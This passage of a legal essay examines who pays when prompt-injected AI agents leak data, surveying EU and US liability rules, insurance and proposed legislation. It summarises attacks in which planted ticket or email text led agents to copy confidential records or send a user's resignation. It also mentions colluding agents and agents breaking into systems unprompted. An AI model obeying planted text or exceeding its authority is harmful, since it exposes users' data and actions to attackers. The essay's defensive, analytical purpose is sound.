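English judges have more power over unreasonable liability caps. In St Albans v ICL (1996), a council set its local tax too low because faulty software had overstated the number of taxpayers. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the supplier's £100,000 cap was unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

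A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it. Someone whose details were in a leaked ticket never accepted the vendor's terms, but probably suffered only financial loss or distress. A careless American vendor may therefore be able to rely on the contract against its customer and on the economic loss rule against the victim.

### The EU's new directive

European victims will soon have a stronger claim. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products released on that day under neither set of rules. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products already on the market, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software sold on its own.

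The new definition of a product expressly includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) highlights recital 13, an explanatory note under which the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product, "including by means of inter-connection". That wording closely fits an agent that can direct other agents.

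Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the supplier's liability to the victim. The attacker is a third party, and so is the business that deployed the agent, unless the victim is responsible for that business. A supplier therefore cannot reduce what it owes the victim by arguing that its customer should have changed the settings. It can still argue that the available settings and instructions made the product safe enough not to be defective. A court may reduce the award if the victim was at fault.

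Suppliers have other defences. A manufacturer normally avoids liability if the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was software, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can update its platform retains that control. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, but prompt injection is too well known for this to help a supplier that releases an agent now. The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the platform's manufacturer, but not if the defect is attributable to the platform's design. A model developer would argue that this exception applies when the platform has risky defaults.

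The directive also covers products that a company develops for its own use, which American products liability tends to miss. The company counts as a manufacturer, and the rules apply when it first uses the product commercially in the EU, even if it never sells it. An agent like the one Google ran on its own repository could be covered. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

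A victim who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the victim shows is likely. The supplier can rebut each of these presumptions.

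The main limits are that only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and only for the kinds of damage that the directive lists.

| Loss after an attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's stored photographs | Yes, because the data is not used for professional purposes |
| An agent corrupts a company's ledger | No, because companies cannot claim and the data is professional |
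| An agent leaks a person's medical record | Only if the leak causes listed damage, such as a medically recognised psychological injury |
| An agent sends a person's savings to a thief | Probably not, because purely financial loss is not on the list |
| An agent wrecks a machine used only for work | No, but a worker whom the machine injures can claim |

Most leaks like the one in the Now Assist test would therefore fall outside the directive. The victim would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact, and would usually sue the company that held the data. Where the directive applies, no contract can limit the supplier's liability to the injured person, but a business customer remains bound by the liability cap in its contract.

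Some European politicians want to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to help victims of AI prove fault, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. One Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in the house, saying nobody would call such a product innovative.

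### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and many countries have been slow to pass it. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Seven had taken only initial steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany was among the countries with a bill in parliament, and the reasons published with the bill in the Bundestag describe software as an important product in its own right. On 1 December, Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported that Germany's new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

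If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay. National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier conditions for the presumption that helps claimants in cases involving complex technology, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

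Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, even though it is outside the EU, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as "any goods or electricity". It is doubtful whether that definition covers software supplied online, so a person in Glasgow whose photographs an agent deletes may have to prove negligence where a person in Belfast would not.

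## The view that the loss should be shared, and how it would be divided

A victim can sue more than one defendant. A jury can find that one company let its agent read strangers' text, that another company's agent obeyed a suspicious request, and that the vendor's default setting connected the two. The attacker is also liable, so someone has to decide how much each party pays. Some writers think the ordinary rules for several wrongdoers can settle this, while others think those rules fail when harm passes between agents that belong to different companies.

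In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an article for the insurance trade, Douglas reports a July 2026 study that examined 559 opinions from US federal courts where the parties' arguments involved AI. The researchers found that judges had mainly applied existing doctrines and had not invented new ones for AI. This gives the first group only modest support, because the Solicitors Journal survey found no decided case directly on AI agents, let alone on a pair of them.

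### How courts divide a loss

A leaked record is what lawyers call an indivisible injury. The first agent's request, the second agent's compliance and the vendor's default all led to the same leak, and no part of it can be attributed to one company alone.

The traditional rule for such injuries is joint and several liability, under which the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. A wrongdoer that pays more than its share can then claim contribution, which is reimbursement from the others according to their shares. If one of them has vanished or gone bankrupt, the remaining wrongdoers bear the shortfall. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only the percentage the jury assigns to it, and the victim bears any shortfall.

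American states have chosen very different mixtures of joint and several liability. A 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams lists Arkansas as having several liability only. California makes defendants in injury and property damage cases jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as distress. In an earlier edition of the chart, the firm describes Maine as keeping full joint and several liability and Louisiana as abandoning it unless the wrongdoers conspired to commit an intentional or wilful act. The American Law Institute found no dominant rule to restate in its 2000 Restatement on apportionment, so it set out five alternative tracks. For a victim whose record passed between companies in two or three states, which state's law applies could matter more than who was careless.

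English law keeps joint and several liability as its general rule, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the judge divide the loss among the wrongdoers as seems just. Similarly, under the EU's data protection regulation, organisations that are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage each owe the victim the entire sum and can recover the others' shares afterwards. The new product directive's rule on third parties has a similar effect.

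A deployer that is itself the victim must first subtract its own share of fault from its claim. In most American states it recovers nothing if that share exceeds about half, and in a few, including Maryland and Virginia, it generally recovers nothing if it was careless at all.

### Comparing a careless party with a deliberate one

Dividing the loss by percentage of fault works tolerably well among careless companies, but badly when one wrongdoer acted on purpose, because jurors naturally give that person most of the blame. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) is an extreme example. The owner of an Indianapolis motel hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and gave him a master keycard. The man walked off the job after two days, and nobody took the card back or deactivated it. About a month after he was hired, he robbed and murdered a guest,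 James Santelli, in Santelli's room. There had been four armed robberies at the motel in less than four years.

The jury put the loss at $2,070,000 and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the motel owner and 1% to Santelli. Under several liability, the owner owed $41,400. The trial judge thought the percentages were against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on them, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order.

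The forgotten keycard closely resembles the stored credential that let Google's triage agent pass as a collaborator. The jury assigned the murderer 97% of the responsibility, and a jury might assign a hacker nearly as much.

The law professor Ellen Bublick found in *The End Game of Tort Reform* (2003) that most courts that had faced the question refused to divide fault by percentage between careless and deliberate defendants. Some relied on the wording of state statutes, some thought that intent and carelessness differ in kind, and some thought that a defendant should not reduce its liability by pointing to the wrong it had a duty to prevent. A growing minority did divide fault this way because they wanted each defendant to pay a fair share, saw intent and carelessness as different degrees of fault, and trusted juries to weigh them.

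Bublick objects that comparing fault, as the minority does, can in effect remove the duty. In Brandon v. County of Richardson, two men raped Teena Brandon, who reported them to a Nebraska sheriff. The sheriff made no arrest, and within days the men murdered Brandon. The trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 award for non-economic loss to the murderers, leaving the county to pay about $17,000 in all. The state's supreme court reversed that division because Nebraska law did not allow it.

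Other states do include intentional wrongs in the fault a jury apportions. The Utah Supreme Court held this in Graves v. North Eastern Services (2015), and the Colorado Supreme Court had read its state's statute the same way in 2000. Hawaii has kept the older rule of joint and several liability for cases with an intentional wrong. According to case notes from the Hawaii State Legislature, a ruling on appeal made a condominium association jointly and severally liable with a murderer.

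Washington tries to divide the damage instead of the blame. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), a lawyer had worked for a man who posed as an attorney and stole his clients' money. The Washington Supreme Court held that negligent defendants are jointly liable only for damage their negligence caused, not for damage from other people's intentional acts. This rule may work when a thief takes some of the money and a careless lawyer loses the rest. It would be very hard to apply to a leak that neither the attacker nor the deployer could have caused alone.

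### Section 14

The Restatement (Third) on apportionment offers a compromise that lets the jury assign a percentage of responsibility to the deliberate wrongdoer without leaving the victim to bear that share. Under Section 14, a defendant liable for failing to protect someone "from the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes its own share and is jointly and severally liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share. In Santelli, this rule would have raised the motel owner's liability from $41,400 to $2,049,300.

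Section 14 originated in cases about motels and car parks, but it also fits planted content fairly well. Much the same proof that defeats a deployer's superseding-cause defence also brings the deployer within the section. The section fits best where the defendant had a duty to protect the victim, as the employer did in Dittman. The first deployer, whose agent merely relayed the text, can argue that it never undertook to protect anyone's records, and a vendor can argue that its fault was in design.

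The section also applies only if courts adopt it. Indiana's intermediate appeals court did so in Santelli, but the Indiana Supreme Court vacated that opinion and declined to adopt the section, because the state's comparative fault statute had replaced joint liability with a division of fault among everyone involved.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker's text causes a leak of personal details and the people affected lose $1,000,000. The police never find the attacker. The jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the attacker, 15% to the first deployer, 20% to the second deployer and 15% to the vendor.

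Under several liability, the three companies pay $150,000, $200,000 and $150,000, so the victims receive $500,000 and lose the rest.

Under section 14, the second deployer alone can be made to pay $700,000, which covers its own 20% and the attacker's 50%. If the other two companies pay their own shares, the victims recover everything. The second deployer may sue the attacker for the extra $500,000, but that claim is worthless unless someone finds the attacker.

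With full joint and several liability, the victims can collect $1,000,000 from whichever company has the money, and the three companies then settle up among themselves. Their shares add up to 50%, so if they divide the attacker's share in proportion, the first deployer bears 15/50 of the loss ($300,000), the second deployer 20/50 ($400,000), and the vendor 15/50 ($300,000). In a state that did not redistribute the attacker's share in this way, the result would depend on which company the victims sued. If the second deployer paid the whole sum and could recover only the others' original shares, it would bear $700,000.

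The rules differ even more if the second deployer is bankrupt.

| Rule | Victims collect if all three companies can pay | Victims collect if the second deployer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Section 14, applied to the second deployer only | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Section 14, applied to all three companies | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Full joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

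The $800,000 arises because section 14 makes each company responsible for the attacker's share, but not for another careless company's.

California's mixed rule for injury cases would give a result in between. If it applied here, and the loss were $600,000 in economic harm and $400,000 in distress, the victims could collect all of the economic loss and half of the distress damages, or $800,000.

The share of fault the jury assigns to the attacker matters a great deal under several liability and hardly at all under the other rules. If the jury assigned the attacker 90% and the companies 3%, 4% and 3%, several liability would yield only $100,000. Under section 14, the second deployer could still owe $940,000, or 94% of the loss, with only 4% of the fault. That looks unfair, but the 4% measures how its blame compares with a criminal's, and its carelessness was a necessary cause of the whole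 leak. This argument is convincing for a company that knowingly exposed other people's records but less so for the dentist with a rented booking agent, which is one reason to confine section 14 to defendants with a clear duty to protect.

### Three problems with agents of different owners

Srinivasan, a master's student at Berkeley's law school, argued in June 2026 that these rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it. When a coordinating agent chooses other companies' specialist agents while running, no human has picked the combination. Srinivasan imagines Company X's agent handing a task to Company Y's agent, which calls Company Z's, and identifies three doctrinal problems.

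The rule on component parts assumes a fixed product, so a court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer assembled a product out of parts it never specified. This is a difficulty for product liability, but a negligence claim does not need an assembler. The claimant can argue that it was careless to let an agent pass a stranger's instructions to any other agent it could find.

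Employers are routinely liable for things their employees do that they never authorised and would have forbidden, so Srinivasan overstates the requirement for this liability in saying that a principal must have authorised the agent's specific actions. Srinivasan also says that California's Assembly Bill 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted on its own, but each company loses it for its own system. The bill does leave open how to divide the loss among them.

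The remaining problem is proof. Srinivasan points out that the rules on joint wrongdoers help only if someone can identify what each company contributed, and most systems keep no record of what passes between agents. Without that record, the claimant cannot show which agent caused the harm, and the court has no basis for setting each company's percentage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour emerges only when the agents interact.

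Courts have sometimes made defendants bear the burden of missing evidence. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each to prove that the pellet was not his. A claim involving a chain of agents is easier in one way, because every link that passed on the attacker's request was necessary to the leak and the claimant need not pick one. The claimant must still prove that each company was careless, and Summers does not help with that.

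When nobody can separate the causes, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) predicts that courts will revert to joint and several liability, partly to avoid complex litigation and a battle of experts. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues mathematically that responsibility in groups of people and agents cannot always be divided among individuals, and it cites joint and several liability as a precedent for holding several parties collectively liable. Lawyers might therefore reach the same result without new legislation, but only in states that still have joint liability.

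*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as another model, since it makes a firm liable as a single entity for what its members do together. The model suits a company that runs both agents. Two companies whose agents merely call each other do not form a single entity that can be sued, and they are not partners, because they do not run a business together or share its profits.

Srinivasan asks legislators to choose one of three rules for allocating liability in such cases: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The worked example shows the practical difference between the first two. The presumption gives the victim one obvious defendant, and it fits the Now Assist demonstration, where ServiceNow built the Orchestrator that brought in the second agent.

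The presumption suits the shop and its supplier less well. The shop's agent started the exchange, but the supplier held the addresses and decided what its own agent would release on request. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* warns that if only the coordinating agent carries liability, nobody has a reason to improve the agents below it. The presumption also falls on the agent's developer, who may have had no say in how the shop used it. Srinivasan also proposes logging at every handoff and a standard identity for each agent. Without these, the facts needed to apply even a good allocation rule would often be missing.

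### Do some cascades have no proximate cause?

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that when a compromise at one point spreads to other agents that are each working properly, the resulting cascade has "no proximate cause in the sense tort law requires". If that were right, nobody would be liable for any of the loss, so dividing it would be pointless.

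An attacker who deliberately starts a cascade can be liable for harm far down the chain. Suppose an attacker plants text in a message to a shop. The shop's agent repeats it to a supplier's agent, which repeats it to a courier's, and so on until a tenth company's agent leaks its customers' addresses. The attacker's act is a cause of the leak, and under section 33 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. The attacker need not have known that the tenth company existed if the plan was for the text to spread and collect whatever it could. An attacker who wanted only the shop's records could dispute liability for the other companies' losses, but section 33 also gives deliberate wrongdoers a wider scope of liability than careless ones.

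For the companies in between, proximate cause is a matter of degree. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), two American tort scholars, note that the Restatement's rule on independent acts is one application of its general test of risk. That test does not depend on the number of links in the chain. If the shop was careless because its agent could carry a stranger's instructions into other companies' systems, a leak at the tenth company may be within the risk that made the shop careless. A long chain still makes this harder to prove, particularly if several of the later companies ignored obvious warnings.

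Courts have handled physical cascades in this way. In January 1959 a ship broke loose from its dock on the Buffalo River, struck another ship and set it adrift, and both hit a drawbridge that the city's crew had failed to raise in time. The wreckage dammed the river and flooded property upstream. In the Kinsman Transit litigation, a federal appeals court held in 1964 that the shipowner, the dock operator and the city were all liable for the flood damage. In 1968 the same court rejected claims by businesses that had paid extra because the blocked river kept them from their grain, because the connection to those losses was too remote. Most victims of an agent cascade would have financial losses, so the 1968 ruling may be a bigger obstacle to their claims than any doubt about the chain of causation.

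The claim is stronger where no one meant harm. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a simulated market in which agents instructed to act safely still converged on collusive prices. In that case the missing element may be carelessness rather than proximate cause, since perhaps nobody acted unreasonably. They also observe that some harms show up only as statistics across a population, so that no single victim has a claim. Planted text that tilted thousands of shopping agents slightly towards one seller could cause this kind of harm, and a public regulator would be better placed than any buyer to act on it.

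Supporters of sharing the loss argue, finally, that technical attribution is often impossible under worst-case assumptions. Security researchers are right to assume an opponent who forges everything, but a civil court asks only whether the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true, and it may accept an ordinary message log unless someone gives it reason to suspect tampering.

### Indemnity clauses

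Businesses can change these results by contract. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover specified losses of the other. Like a liability cap, the clause does not bind the victims, but it determines who bears the cost afterwards.

In the invented example, the vendor bore $300,000 after contribution. If the second deployer had promised to indemnify the vendor against any claim arising from its use of the platform, the second deployer would bear $700,000. A contract can also cap the vendor's liability. If the vendor's total liability to the second deployer could not exceed $200,000, and the cap covered claims for contribution, the second deployer would absorb the other $100,000 of the vendor's share and bear $500,000.

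American courts interpret indemnity clauses narrowly if the clauses would protect a company from its own negligence. In Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction (1987), the Texas Supreme Court required express wording to cover a company's own negligence, and many other states also look for clear wording. A customer's promise to cover claims "arising from use of the service" might therefore not cover a claim that the vendor's default settings were negligent.

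A supplier could reasonably ask a shop to cover losses caused by requests sent with the shop's key, because the shop can control its agent and the supplier cannot. But a complete indemnity would leave the supplier with little reason to question a strange request. A better clause would cover only the kinds of requests the two businesses had agreed on, which would also give a court a written standard for what the supplier should have noticed.

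Contracts help least when agents find one another without their owners' involvement. The shop and the supplier may each have a contract with their own platform but none with each other. An indemnity also protects a vendor only as far as the company that gave it can pay, so a vendor that relied on a small customer's promise could still end up compensating the victims itself.

### Insurance

The value of these rights often depends on insurance. If a deployer is bankrupt, its insurer can still pay its share, provided the policy covers the loss. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's right to sue the other wrongdoers, so many lawsuits over how to divide a loss would be between insurers.

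Most policies were not written with agents in mind. Insurers use the term "silent AI" for policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses, and Douglas reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is under such policies. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026), the actuary James Li sorts some hypothetical incidents by the type of policy that would cover them. If an agent leaks its credentials, the loss falls under cyber insurance. If an agent sends a settlement offer to the wrong claimant, the loss falls under errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes. If two agents disclose a client's affairs while working together, the loss may fall under either, so two insurers could each refer the claim to the other.

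Existing disputes about deceived employees give some guidance. In Medidata v. Federal Insurance (2018), fraudsters sent emails that seemed to come from a company's president, and staff wired them about $4.8 million. The insurer argued that computer fraud cover did not apply because employees had made the transfer themselves, but a federal appeal court held that the fake emails had directly caused the loss. If planted text made an agent send the money, the insurer would have even less of a human decision to point to. However, a policy that applies only if an employee was deceived would not cover that loss.

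Some insurers are closing the gap by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A broad exclusion for losses "arising out of" such AI would probably apply to losses caused by a hijacked agent, even if the careless act was a person's choice of settings. Anat Lior, who also advises an insurer, told Douglas that adapting existing cover would be better than broad exclusions. She expects insurers to move slowly until a large loss forces them to revise their policies.

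Caution is understandable because, as Li notes, agents do not behave the same way every time and leave few records of what they did, which makes the risk hard to price. Unlike the risk of car crashes, the risk is also correlated, because one dangerous default setting can expose every customer of a platform in the same week.

### Strict liability and compulsory cover

Lior would make AI companies strictly liable for now, because the technology is new and opaque, which makes carelessness hard to prove, and because several companies can contribute to one system. She expects courts to return to negligence once AI companies have developed safety features comparable to seat belts and airbags. Under strict liability, the victims in the invented example would have to prove only that a company's agent or platform caused the leak, not that the company was careless. Strict liability would not settle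 how the companies divide the damages, since a jury cannot compare their fault if nobody has examined it. Courts would have to compare how much each company contributed to the leak, which again raises Srinivasan's problem of missing records.

Without a statute, judges could reach that result only by treating the use of agents as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* suggests that courts may do so if cascades harm outsiders too often. But under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Using office agents to handle tickets and invoices meets neither condition.

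Legislators could instead require deployers to buy insurance, as drivers must. That would compensate the victims of a careless deployer that had no money, but would not by itself cover what an attacker owes if nobody finds them. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could cover the attacker's $500,000 without charging it to a company with 15% of the fault. All deployers would bear its cost, including the careful ones, and a fair levy would be hard to set while actuaries lack reliable figures on losses.

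### The Phantom Agent paper

The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, propose assigning responsibility by asking when an agent's conduct counts as intentional. Their paper on what they call the phantom agent separates an agent's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary for the law firm Jones Walker (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, so they could attribute an agent's conduct to a person or business without treating the agent as a legal person.

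Lee and colleagues suggest five factors: how far the system departed from what a human directed, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where its owner deployed it. They stress that these are not yet a recognised legal test.

The factors are useful when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, but they could mislead a court in a case of planted content. A hijacked agent departs sharply from its deployer's directions and may overcome several obstacles to reach a confidential file, so it would score high on the first two factors. Yet it was the attacker who intended the harm. If a court also attributed that intent to the deployer, the deployer would be an intentional wrongdoer, jointly and severally liable for the whole injury under section 12 of the Restatement on apportionment. Its insurer might also refuse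 to pay, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured intended. A deployer that only chose its settings badly should not face either result.

### The senators' proposal

Congress may settle part of this. On 29 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would also clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. LaCasse calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* and reports that Hawley planned to introduce it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their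 models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two had introduced it.

The bill responds to agents that broke into other systems without an outsider's instructions. Its makers and users correspond roughly to the vendor and the deployers, but recklessness is a demanding standard because it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A company that never learned that its agents were grouped together was probably only careless. In the invented example, such a rule might not make any of the three companies liable, although state negligence law would still apply unless Congress displaced it. It is also unclear whether someone who plants text in another company's ticket has "deployed" an agent or merely misused one.

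At a Senate hearing the next day, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. But he warned that hacking statutes written for human offenders may fail because they require proof of intent. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack, and proposed strict liability for serious injuries or deaths. Strict liability of that kind would help a patient whose dose a hijacked agent had changed, but it would not cover the ordinary victim of a leak.

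Political support is uncertain. Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee mostly emphasised competition with China. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, which could put Assembly Bill 316 at risk. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would do little for victims of planted content if a deployer made most of the careless choices.

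## Was the attack foreseeable?

Many people could have guessed that a stranger would try to hijack the agents in the Now Assist and ADK demonstrations, though nobody who set up the agents could have known the exact words that would work. All four views of who should pay depend on whether being able to expect an attempt is enough to make an attack foreseeable.

Foreseeability affects whether the attacker's wrong excuses a careless company, whether a deployer was negligent, and whether a supplier's design is defective. A jury dividing a loss will probably assign more fault to a company that had received a warning than to one that had not. Vicarious and strict liability depend much less on foreseeability, which is partly why they appeal to claimants.

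### Two descriptions of the same attack

The Now Assist attack can be described accurately in general or specific terms, and the choice affects whether it seems foreseeable. The claimant's lawyer will prefer to say that a stranger planted text that misled the agent, a risk that anyone who had read about prompt injection would recognise. The defendant's lawyer will prefer to say that a stranger's ticket made the ticket-reading agent bring in a record-management agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the stranger's own. Few people had imagined that before Costello did it. Lawyers call this a dispute about the level of generality.

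OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent found that it could plant instructions in an email. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A reasonable person would not have predicted the resignation, but could easily have predicted that an agent with access to a mailbox might send a message its user did not want.

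British judges have disagreed about how broadly to describe an accident when deciding whether it was foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Soon afterwards, in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, the Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a factory worker who was burned after a lid slipped into a vat of molten liquid. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but the lid had set off a chemical reaction that threw the liquid out, and they thought nobody could have expected that. If they had asked only whether hot liquid might burn someone, the worker would have won.

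A sensible way to choose how to describe the attack is to ask what someone needed to know to take the precaution the defendant left out. A company that let an agent read strangers' tickets while using an administrator's privileges needed to know only that planted text can misdirect an agent. A company accused of failing to keep two agents apart also needed to know that one agent can pass a stranger's instructions to another. This method follows the test in section 34 of the Restatement (Third), which looks to the risks that made the conduct careless. It also gives claimants a reason to base their claims on excessive privileges where the facts allow, because the danger of planted text became public before the danger of agents misdirecting each other.

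### General categories of harm

Several scholars favour the general description. Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise harm. Everyone who relies on an AI system knows that it makes errors. Current systems also do limited tasks, so the harms they might cause, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, are easy to list. Herbosch accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous, because even the category of harm could become unpredictable.

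Connecting agents brings that change closer, because a deployer that does not know which other agents its agent can reach cannot list the possible harms. Not knowing is a weak excuse for a large business, which could find out about the connections or restrict them, and a better one for a small customer whose vendor never mentioned them. Herbosch's discussion of product defects also leaves out weaknesses that expose agents to hacking, so the article supports the general description but does not address a crime by a stranger.

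*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) applies similar reasoning to proximate cause. It divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions, and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals that people did not give it. Alignment failures are the hardest for the law because the general danger is well known but each failure comes as a surprise. Lior thinks it is fair to require only that the general danger be foreseeable, since companies know about the problem and sell the technology anyway. Otherwise they could use the problem to avoid liability every time. The Restatement (Third) leaves how broadly to define the danger to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts, usually a jury.

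A hijacked agent does not quite fit Lior's categories, because Lior describes misuse as the work of malicious creators, and an agent's creators are innocent when an outsider plants the text. Lior's reasoning still applies, because OpenAI and Google both offer agents while acknowledging that planted text will remain a danger.

However, a risk can be described too generally. Lior cites the story of an AI that destroys the earth while trying to make as many paper clips as possible, and concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are certainly foreseeable. If a story like that is enough, every harm involving AI is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. The description has to be specific enough that a company could have done something about the risk.

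According to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would also hold a developer liable if it should have anticipated the general type of risk. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure what courts will do, and Abungu adds that one judge could call an accident foreseeable while another calls the same accident a freak event. Hughes and Doughty suggest this worry is justified.

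### Abungu's proposal

Cecil Abungu, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, would reduce the uncertainty by changing one stage of a negligence claim. In American courts, the judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and the jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless and again when deciding proximate cause.

States differ most at the duty stage. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from it. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which lets a judge dismiss a claim as unforeseeable before a jury hears any evidence. Abungu wants courts like New York's to treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when deciding duty. Abungu also wants states like Iowa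 to let only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, defeat the presumption.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted this error, and in some states it could win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go to a jury. The developer could still argue that it had tested the agent carefully or that the death was not a foreseeable consequence of anything it did wrong. Abungu would not change these later stages of the case because detailed evidence belongs there.

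Scholars such as Yavar Bathaee ask how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders cannot. Abungu replies that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created by choosing designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and by deliberately giving agents independence. One objection is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but Abungu answers that courts have often found common practices careless.

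The reply is only partly convincing for planted content. Developers did choose a technology that reads instructions and data together. But the more transparent alternatives Abungu mentions, such as simple decision trees, could not perform most of the tasks that agents do. Developers also warn about planted text themselves, so the danger is not hidden inside the model. A claimant who shows those warnings to a judge may not need a special rule.

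The proposal is also deliberately narrow, covering only claims against AI developers for injury to body or mind. A patient injured because a hijacked agent changed their dose could rely on it against the developer, but not against the hospital. A company with a corrupted ledger could not rely on it at all, and neither could most people whose details had leaked. For these claimants, much depends on what the defendant could have known at the time.

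### Public warnings

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) recounts that Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions in outside content could hijack an application that read it. The NCSC warned in August 2023 about connecting language models to other services, and ThreatDown's security blog repeated the warning in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. A software company that deployed an agent to process text from strangers after that summer can hardly claim that it could not have known of the general danger.

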